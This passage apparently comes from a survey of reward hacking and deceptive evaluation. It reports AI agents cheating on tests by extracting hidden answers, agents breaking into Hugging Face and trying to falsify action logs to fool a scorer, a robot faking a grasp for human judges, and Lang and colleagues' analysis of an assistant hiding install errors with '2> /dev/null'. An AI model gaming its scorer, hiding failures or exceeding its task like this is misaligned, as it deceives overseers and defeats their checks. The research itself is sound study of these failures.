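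On this account, an agent could be certain it has a delusion box and still not use it. The formula 1/(2 − r̄) would not apply, because the agent doesn't rank its options by expected reward.

Two arguments are meant to show that training produces reward seekers anyway. One relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send the learner there to take it. But Turner points out that these theorems have conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a robot.

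The other argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanied the reward. If the goal of a training maze is the only red object in it, training also selects for agents that head for red objects. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced people who mostly care about things other than spreading their genes.

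Turner acknowledges several limits to his objection. He restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. If a robot hits the button by accident early in training, it will become more likely to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences. He considers people who strongly value reward for its own sake the best remaining evidence against him. He had also not yet analysed reinforcement learning on language models. These models are trained on text about rewards before they receive any, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

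Turner's argument also doesn't rule out ordinary reward gaming. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, agents didn't have to want reward to learn to use the bucket instead of watering tomatoes. Using the bucket led to high reward, so training made it more frequent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, which is a much stronger condition than having learned a bad habit.

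### Values that fit the reward too closely or too loosely

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, looks at agents that do plan. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) concerns a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, through two processes. One builds up a model of the world and searches for good plans. The other learns how good things are, and stores this in a value function V, an estimate of the reward to come. A standard rule for the second process is temporal-difference learning:

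V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s') − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Because the agent judges plans by V, hearing about a delusion box changes its picture of the world but doesn't change its values, whereas using the box does. Suppose that α is 0.1, that the agent initially values honest work at 0.5 and the box at 0, that the box gives a reward of 1, and that later rewards don't count. After n uses, the agent values the box at 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.5 at the seventh use. Ring and Orseau's agent would have worked out the box's advantage beforehand, but this one has to try the box several times, and something other than its values has to make it do so.

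If learning continues for long enough and the agent tries enough things, V fits the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, if people's approval is part of the reward, a capable agent could end up forcing people to approve. The obvious remedy is to stop learning early by setting α to zero, but then the values may fit too loosely. They depend on what the agent happened to learn first, and they rest on vague concepts, such as human flourishing, which may give strange results in situations unlike any the agent has met.

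There may not be a good moment to stop. Byrnes suspects that an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed right after they catch it. In that case, the agent has the wrong value from the start, and stopping early preserves it. He prefers to block some updates and allow others, but says he has no complete solution.

An agent may also protect its values on its own. Byrnes compares this to his decision never to try cigarettes, so that he wouldn't become addicted. Turner's robot leaves the button alone for the same reason. This helps the designers only if the agent's values are the ones they wanted. A robot that had learned to hide dirt under a rug would have just as much reason to avoid experiences that might change its values.

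One commenter thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about values in unfamiliar situations, because language models can already reason about moderately unfamiliar moral cases using what they have absorbed from human culture. Nobody has built the kind of AI Byrnes describes, so his account remains theoretical.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

Recent language-model agents look for ways around a scoring rule. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR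 had tested with the same agent software.

METR's estimate depends enormously on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

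METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A model can get the same score by solving a long task or by finding the answer in a hidden file. The test doesn't show why a model looked for the file. METR was testing a finished model, so rewards weren't changing the network during the test. The cheating could come from habits that earned reward in training, or from a wish for a high score. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often models cheat.

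A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read the records of the agents' actions, but these agents expected it to, so they looked for ways to falsify those records.

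A falsified record works much like a delusion box for the scorer. Some of the agents tested a technique that sent the same false output to both the record and the agent itself, but the purpose was to fool the scorer. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents will study the process that scores them and try to influence it, even when this takes them far outside their task.

It is much weaker evidence that these agents valued a high score for its own sake. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. An agent that maximized only its own reward would have no obvious reason to do that. A learned habit of passing any test by any available means would explain much of the same behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether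 it was part of a broader pattern. A more direct test, based on Turner's definition, would have an agent choose repeatedly between completing a task for no score and getting a score for a task it hasn't done.

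## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp: judges who see video

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent without writing a reward function. People compare short videos of the agent, and a network learns from their answers what to reward. OpenAI's post announcing the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked to the people judging the videos as if it had grasped the object.

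### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

The method is meant for tasks where people can recognize success but can't easily define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, since it is unclear how to compute from a robot's sensors whether the egg has turned out well.

While the agent acts, a program picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches both clips and chooses the better one or calls them equally good. If the person says they can't compare the clips, the program drops the pair. Each answer takes three to five seconds on average.

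A reward model r̂ gives each observation and action a score. The score of a clip σ is the sum of these, written S(σ). The method assumes that people prefer clip σ¹ to clip σ² with probability

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp S(σ¹) / [exp S(σ¹) + exp S(σ²)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If they are 3 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

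loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

over all the recorded comparisons. Here μ(1) is 1 if the person chose σ¹, 0 if they chose σ², and ½ if they called the clips equal, and μ(2) is 1 − μ(1). In the example, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person chose the higher-scoring clip and 2.13 if they chose the other one, so a surprising answer changes the reward model a lot more.

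Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference in score.

The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ as its reward. The judges compare clips of its new behaviour, and their answers further improve the reward model. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

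A reward learned this way can't depend on anything the judges don't see. The usual reward functions for the simulated robots penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't directly see torques. In that case, they knew beforehand what the video would leave out.

### The hand in front of the object

The video of the grasping robot didn't show depth, so a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look the same. If people can't tell the two apart, they will choose each about half the time. The loss is then smallest when P = 0.5, so the reward model learns to give both the same reward. Placing the hand in front of the object is presumably easier than closing it around the object, so the robot learns to place it in front.

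The reward model correctly predicts the judges' answers, so it has not made a mistake here. More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't help. The blue-pixel room had the same problem with identical images, but its agent was imagined, whereas here the judges are people and the agent is a real, trained one.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so the judges could easily estimate depth. The lines changed the observation kernel O, so the two states no longer produced the same picture. The post reports that this addressed the particular problem. But somebody first had to notice that the hand was holding nothing, and the next exploit might not involve depth. The post gives no figures on how often the robot faked a grasp or how many comparisons it had received.

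### Feedback that stops too early

Agents can also exploit mistakes that any judge would catch, if nobody shows the judge the new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so the same volley went on forever. The early clips showed unskilled play, so they didn't cover the situations the agent reached as it improved, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

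Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned nine Atari games from human demonstrations and comparisons of clips. The reward model's only input was the screen, and the experimenters blacked out the score so that the model couldn't simply read it. In most of the experiments, a program with access to the score made the comparisons, so the judge made no mistakes.

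The experimenters took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that learned alongside their reward model, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

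The frozen reward model had already guided one agent to a good score. It was accurate on the kind of play that agent had produced and the judge had compared, but the new agent could reach other situations where the model made errors. When feedback continues during training, the exploit soon appears in the clips, the judge marks it down, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen feedback. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially if the comparisons contained errors.

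Continued feedback works only if the judge can recognize the exploit in a clip of less than two seconds. OpenAI collected human comparisons throughout training, but this didn't help with the grasping robot because the fake grasp looked real to the judges.

Human judges also caused problems in the Atari experiments. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, probably to encourage exploration, but the agents got stuck in repetitive, useless behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalized deaths, although deaths don't lower the game score. Their goal therefore differed from the one the score measures, and this difference would remain even if they saw everything and made no mistakes.

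### A language model watches the robot

By 2026, researchers were also using vision-language models as judges. These networks take images and text and produce text. They are cheaper than human judges and can score every episode, including, in some projects, videos generated by a learned world model.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), such a model receives a robot's task instruction and a video, and answers whether the robot has succeeded. Its answer, 1 or 0, is the reward. The researchers first trained a simulated robot arm on a task called Assemble-Nut using only these rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

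Since there were no true successes, every reward in that run was a false positive. The rising curve shows the judge's false-positive rate on the arm's behavior at the time. The judge did not change during training, but the arm increasingly did things that the judge wrongly scored as success. It often scored an attempt as a success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up an object.

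Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewords the instruction using a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task. People or a simulator mark when the task is complete. A program cuts every demonstration into many clips, each of which runs from the start to a different moment, and the judge scores them all. A second model then looks at some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

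TNR + 0.01 · TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it accepts. This continues for 100 rounds.

Because TPR has a small weight, avoiding false positives matters far more than recognizing every success. A judge that always answers no therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that reach an instruction causing this behavior rarely move away from it, so the experimenters run several searches with different starting points and models and keep the best result.

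In a task where the arm had to move a can, the new instruction cut the false-positive rate on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the true-positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. This can be a good trade. Suppose the same rates hold for 1,000 episodes early in training, of which 20 succeed. With the original instruction, the judge rewards all 20 successes and about 256 failures, so 93% of the rewards go to failures. With the new instruction, it rewards about 14 successes and no failures.

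Many of the new instructions describe what objects look like and list conditions for success. Some describe the scene incorrectly but still work better. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looks red to the model when the gripper is next to it.

The agents also did better, which is more convincing than the figures for the clips. On four tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, including Assemble-Nut, the success rate rose by up to 40%. A real robot that had to put a lid on a pot did about as well with the reworded judge as with a hand-written test of success. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original judge.

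A false-positive rate of zero on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee much about an agent that is still learning. Every failure in the demonstrations is a successful attempt that isn't finished yet. None shows a hand hiding an object from the camera, so nothing steers the search toward an instruction that rules this out. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording could fit the demonstrations too closely if the visual conditions later change.

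### Teaching a judge what failure looks like

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and people had checked the reference scores. No model did well on all the tasks.

Training a better judge is difficult because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues made failures from these by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so a video of a robot putting a cup on a shelf might become a failed attempt to put it in the sink. They also cut videos off early to show partial progress. The two models they trained on about 45,000 scored episodes placed first and fourth in the test. Rewards from the larger model also trained a real robot better than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, but rewards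 from people worked best.

Choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of videos assumes that this accuracy carries over to training. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this in three simulated tasks, where the correlation between a judge's accuracy on new episodes and the success of the agents trained with it was 0.83. But the judges were all versions of one model at different stages of its training, and had learned from videos of those same tasks.

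Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments suggest more caution. They included the RoboReward model among four rival judges in MetaWorld, and it led to no successes. Only the other two rivals that query a model directly led to any, and one of those was the judge with the original instruction. The agents may have failed without exploiting RoboReward, because MetaWorld's simulated scenes look different from the real robots it was trained on, and a judge that is wrong about unfamiliar images can also prevent an agent from learning.

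### A reward for moving pixels

In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a reward at every time step. The model should have answered that the robot was doing the opposite. Instead, it wrote a short program that compared each sampled frame with the previous one and used the average pixel difference, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward.

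That program rewards motion, so a robot that waved the shirt about could score higher than one that carefully unfolded it. However, nobody trained a robot on this reward, so the example shows a judge's mistake but not an agent exploiting it. The example also comes from a single query. Memmel and colleagues attribute the mistake to confirmation bias and suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to contradict what a user tells them.

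The Describe and Assess method separates describing the video from scoring it. One call to the model lists the objects in the scene. Another describes the video without being given the task, so the task can't bias the description towards success. A final call uses the description and the instruction to list what success would look like, then scores the robot's progress against that list. On three real-robot set-ups, agents trained with these scores had success rates 95%, 15% and 45% higher than agents trained with other judges.

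Describing the video in a separate step before judging it should help when the video contains evidence that the judge overlooks. It probably wouldn't have helped with the grasping robot, because a model that saw only the flat image would presumably describe a hand holding an object, and the assessor would have no reason to doubt it. The method also usually samples only a few frames, such as eight, and fills in the rewards between them, so it can miss a brief event.

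### Correcting for a judge's error rate

Similar judges score computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) show a vision-language model the task and the final screenshot and ask it whether the agent completed the task. They expect the judge to make mistakes, so they correct the reward to account for these.

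Let f be the share of failures that the judge accepts, and m the share of successes that it misses. If r* is 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, the judge's verdict v has the expected value

E[v | r*] = f + (1 − m − f) · r*

Solving for r* gives the corrected reward

r̂ = (v − f) / (1 − m − f)

For example, with f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, a "yes" gives a reward of 1.6 and a "no" gives −0.4. A true success then receives 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a failure receives 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors average out. This requires m + f to be less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, a "yes" is equally likely after a success or a failure, and if it is greater than 1, a "yes" is more likely after a failure.

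Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux. They set a third of these aside, with known outcomes, to estimate the judge's error rates on each system. They then trained agents on the remaining tasks and measured their success on three existing benchmarks:

| Reward used in training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, the original agent | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
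| Uncorrected, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 29.9% |
| Corrected, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% | 31.5% |
| Uncorrected, an agent for each system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, an agent for each system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% | 35.9% |

With a separate agent for each system, the corrected reward improved the average by 12.6 percentage points over the original agent and by 5.1 points over the uncorrected reward. With one agent for all systems, the correction added only 1.6 points.

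It is unclear why the correction helps. On any one system, it multiplies every verdict by the same positive number and subtracts the same constant. If episodes have a fixed length, an agent that gets more "yes" verdicts than another therefore still gets more reward, and the correction can't change which agent is best. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, but add that the scale of rewards can affect how stable training is. The 5.1-point gain probably comes from this, and perhaps partly from chance. It isn't evidence that the correction removed any incentive to fool the judge.

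### When the agent seeks out the errors

In the formula, f is a property of the judge, but it also depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent learns to make the screen look as if the task is finished when it isn't, and this fools the judge 90% of the time. With the same f and m as above, its average corrected reward is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.4. An honest agent that completes every task gets only 1, because the judge misses some of its successes. An honest agent that completes 40% of its tasks, which is closer to the agents in the table, gets 0.4. An agent that fakes completion gets more than that if it fools the judge more than 40% of the time.

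If the designers measured the error rates again on the new agent's screens and m were still 0.3, they would find f = 0.9, and 1 − m − f would be −0.2. That violates the formula's condition, because a "yes" from the judge is now evidence of failure. The noise model holds only while the agent's failures resemble the ones used to measure f.

Sumyk and Kosovan say that the error rates may shift as an agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for each application or type of task. This would help with ordinary shifts, but an agent can also look for the judge's mistakes within a type of task. Checking a sample of the current agent's episodes throughout training would detect the problem sooner, for the same reason that continuing feedback worked in the Atari games. The judge in those checks needs to see more than the final screenshot.

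In their own experiments, true success increased on every benchmark, so the agents can't have learned mainly exploitation. That is encouraging for training runs of that size, but we can't infer from it what a more capable agent would do with more training.

### Ordinary mistakes and amplified ones

A judge that scores a fixed video wrongly is making an ordinary mistake. Optimization amplifies such mistakes when it leads the agent to produce more of the behaviour that the judge scores wrongly. To show this amplification, an experiment must train an agent on the judge's scores and also measure true success.

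*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did both, with vision-language models as the agents. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One simple reward scored only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, not used in training on this task, judged the quality of the replies. For an agent with two billion parameters, the reward rose while the quality of its replies fell by about one point on a ten-point scale. The larger model classified 42.6% of the replies as reward hacking. In a second task, with questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its earlier value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its earlier value.

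Some of these bad replies might have been just as bad before reinforcement learning. To check, Yao and colleagues looked only at questions for which the new reply earned more reward than the old one. If hacking is more common among these replies than among all replies, the gains in reward come disproportionately from hacking. They found this in several settings and concluded that training creates new failures.

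The comparison doesn't quite establish that, since an old reply could have been bad and still have earned slightly less reward. A stricter measure would count only cases where a good reply turned into a bad one that earned more. The larger model doing the judging can also be wrong. Still, mistakes that were there from the start can't easily explain the falling quality.

Larger agents hacked less. With the same simple reward, the rate was 18.3% at 32 billion parameters, and it fell to 11.9% when the reward also compared replies with a reference answer. But adding a check for keywords about the image made hacking more common, because agents could mention the right objects without basing their answers on them. In the chart task, having a model judge whether the reply fitted the image reduced hacking.

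Here is how the experiments compare:

| Experiment | Did an agent train on the judge's scores? | True success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grasping robot | yes | the robot faked a grasp, without published figures |
| Christiano and colleagues, Pong with early feedback only | yes | some agents stopped trying to score |
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward models | yes | fell in three games as predicted reward rose |
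| Gumbsch and colleagues, Assemble-Nut | yes | stayed at zero as predicted reward rose |
| Lee and colleagues, test of 22 judges | no | not applicable |
| Memmel and colleagues, the shirt | no | not applicable |
| Sumyk and Kosovan, desktop tasks | yes | rose |
| Yao and colleagues, refusals | yes | quality fell as reward rose |

The frozen Atari models, Assemble-Nut and the refusals are the best evidence for amplification, since in each case the experimenters measured both reward and true performance throughout training. The Atari result is especially clear because the judge knew the true score, so the errors the agents found were in the reward model. With the grasping robot, the errors came from the judges' limited view, and a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would have reproduced them.

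### Showing the judge more of the screen

A final screenshot may look right even if the agent did something wrong on the way. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a judge on a screenshot from every step. Most of a desktop stays the same from one step to the next, so their method discards unchanged areas and large uniform ones. This lets the judge use high-resolution images, in which a small edit or a brief dialog box can show whether the agent succeeded.

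Song and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, lacked examples of failure, so they made some by pairing recordings of successful work with plausible instructions that didn't match. The resulting judge classified 84.7% of recordings correctly and recognized 87.7% of the successes, compared with 75.0% and 66.5% for GPT-5.2. They also found that a full sequence of screenshots worked much better than a few scattered ones.

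These figures come from recordings of agents that had not trained against this judge. The frozen Atari models were also accurate on the play they had learned from, so the 84.7% figure may not hold once an agent is trained with the judge's verdicts as its reward. Even a complete screen recording omits any error message that the agent kept off the screen.

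## Hidden error messages: human feedback based on partial logs

A software assistant can keep an error message out of a log by adding a few characters to a command. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when human feedback rewards this. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the robot hand that only seemed to grasp, but here the evaluator compares logs instead of videos.

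### Installing CUDA with the errors switched off

An assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. Success earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5.

After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, or it can install CUDA with normal logging, which records both success and failure. It can also add "2> /dev/null" to the install command, which discards error messages, so the log shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r points.

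If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. On average, she then values this log at

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

A log that shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding it therefore pays when

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent benefits from hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If she minds hidden failures much more, say r = 20, hiding stops benefiting the agent once she is just over 20% sure.

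Here are the values of the three plans with r = 1:

| Plan after the drivers | True value, p = 0.5 | Evaluator's value, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | True value, p = 0.1 | Evaluator's value, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At p = 0.5, the assistant should install CUDA openly, but it scores best by hiding errors. At p = 0.1, the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the evaluator is now so suspicious of short logs that the assistant scores best by attempting the installation openly.

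Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore doesn't fix the problem. Lang and colleagues show that stopping never gets the best score as long as the CUDA installation has any chance of succeeding, because installing with hidden errors leaves either the same log as stopping or a log that shows success.

### Too much logging

In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. This time, normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log. A "--verbose" flag shows the success but also produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, which subtracts r points. Installing Python earns 1 point, installing NumPy earns another 5, and a failed attempt loses 1.

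If the log mentions only Python, the evaluator gives probability p_D to a silent success. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the values are:

| Plan after Python | True value | Evaluator's value, p_D = 0.9 | Evaluator's value, p_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install NumPy, normal logging | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The assistant stops when the evaluator is trusting, and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. A sceptical evaluator instead leads it to give up a point of true value to prove each success. The assistant switches between these behaviours at p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5, which is 0.3 here. Normal logging is the best plan, but the evaluator never rates it highest, because a success looks just like stopping while a failure is visible.

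Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by fitting a reward to a simulated evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for that reward. The CUDA results matched the prediction perfectly, and the NumPy results matched in all but four settings. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated evaluator had exactly the beliefs that the theory assumes, so the results aren't evidence of how real people read logs.

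### What the trained policy maximizes

In general, let τ be a run, meaning a sequence of states, and let ℓ(τ) be the log it produces. The true return G(τ) is the discounted sum of the intended rewards R*(s) along the run. After reading a log ℓ, the evaluator has a belief B(τ' | ℓ), which gives a probability to every run τ' that might have produced it. The return she expects is then

G_obs(τ) = Σ_τ' B(τ' | ℓ(τ)) · G(τ')

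Lang and colleagues assume that she chooses between logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, but with the returns she believes in rather than the true ones. Standard RLHF ignores this difference, so it learns G_obs in place of G, up to a constant. With unlimited comparisons and a log that depends on the run without any randomness, the trained policy π maximizes

J_obs(π) = E_π[G_obs(τ)]

and not the true value J(π) = E_π[G(τ)]. The same applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

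The result depends on the evaluator not knowing the policy. If she knew it and reasoned perfectly, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, J_obs would equal J. Once the assistant had learned to hide every CUDA error, she would set p_H to 1. Hiding errors would then score its true value of 3, below the 3.5 for open installation.

The log in this model depends only on the state, which records whether the assistant has hidden an error. By Africa and Ting's definition, hiding errors would therefore count as task-focused, just like sweeping dirt under a rug. The theory avoids this problem by comparing the evaluator's beliefs with what happened, regardless of how a false belief came about.

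### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a run. Lang and colleagues define the two errors as

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))
E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

and write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy. They then compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The evaluator overestimates the policy more, and it scores better with her.
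- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but it is truly worse.

Hiding CUDA errors is deceptive inflation. At p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.5, it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. Verbose logging is overjustification, and Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who uses all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor to explain last week's work. A 15-minute explanation would tell the advisor less but leave the other 45 minutes for planning.

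Their main theorem concerns a truly best policy that doesn't maximize J_obs and a J_obs-maximizing policy that isn't truly best. If the log is deterministic, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. This follows from the identity

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The second policy has a lower J but a higher J_obs, so either Ē⁺ must have risen or Ē⁻ must have fallen.

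The theorem rules out any other kind of failure partly because its definitions are broad. For example, the assistant that stops after Python because the evaluator trusts short logs inflates its performance, but it also meets the definition of overjustification. With normal logging, the evaluator would have underestimated it by 0.25 on average. When it stops, she doesn't underestimate it at all, but the true value falls from 3 to 1. People wouldn't normally call this overjustification, because the assistant hasn't tried to justify anything.

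Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything, so a habit learned from good ratings is enough.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. Designers who knew her beliefs could look for a return function G that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, her choices fit every return function of the form

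G + G' + c, with G' in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant that does not affect the best policy. "G' in ker B" means that, for every log, the changes in G' average to zero under her beliefs. "G' in im Γ" means that some reward on states can produce these changes. The ambiguity is the set of all G' that meet both conditions.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero, so designers can work out the value of a silent success, even though they never see one clearly. Let doing nothing be worth 0. A failed NumPy attempt is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python must be worth 1. At p_D = 0.9, the evaluator values the ambiguous log at 5.5. Since 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 6 = 5.5, a silent success must be worth 6.

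This doesn't work in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her choices would then stay the same if we added 10 points to the return for a success with errors switched off and subtracted 10 from the return for a success with errors left on. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, an assistant trained on this altered return would value hiding errors at 8 and installing with errors left on at −1.5.

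Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs in four settings where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. It chose the right policy in both NumPy settings and one CUDA setting, but in the other CUDA setting it still chose a policy that hid errors. They attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the feedback there was also ambiguous.

If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the assumed beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the learned return. But if several return functions fit the choices equally well, a learner can even end up with a policy worse than the one that maximizes J_obs, so it needs some other basis for choosing a safe return function over a dangerous one.

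### Beliefs about features

Nobody reads a log and assigns a probability to every possible run of the computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Each feature ω has a true strength λ_ω(τ) in a run and a strength ε_ω(o) that the evaluator believes it has after seeing o. If w_ω is how much she values the feature, the true return and her rating are

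G(τ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(τ) w_ω
G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε_ω(o) w_ω

The unknown values w_ω link an evaluator's ratings to the true return. In one example, an evaluator grades four pieces of code. One has a security hole, but she notices no holes in any of them. Her ratings contain no information about how she values security, so they are consistent with both a reward that favours holes and one that penalizes them.

Adding a piece of code with a hole she does notice solves this. Suppose she rates it −4, rates the code with the missed hole 1, and believes the two differ only in the hole. A hole must then be worth −5, so designers who know she missed one can correct the rating of 1 to −4. More generally, ratings determine the return if the true feature strengths of every possible run are linear combinations of the feature strengths the evaluator believes in.

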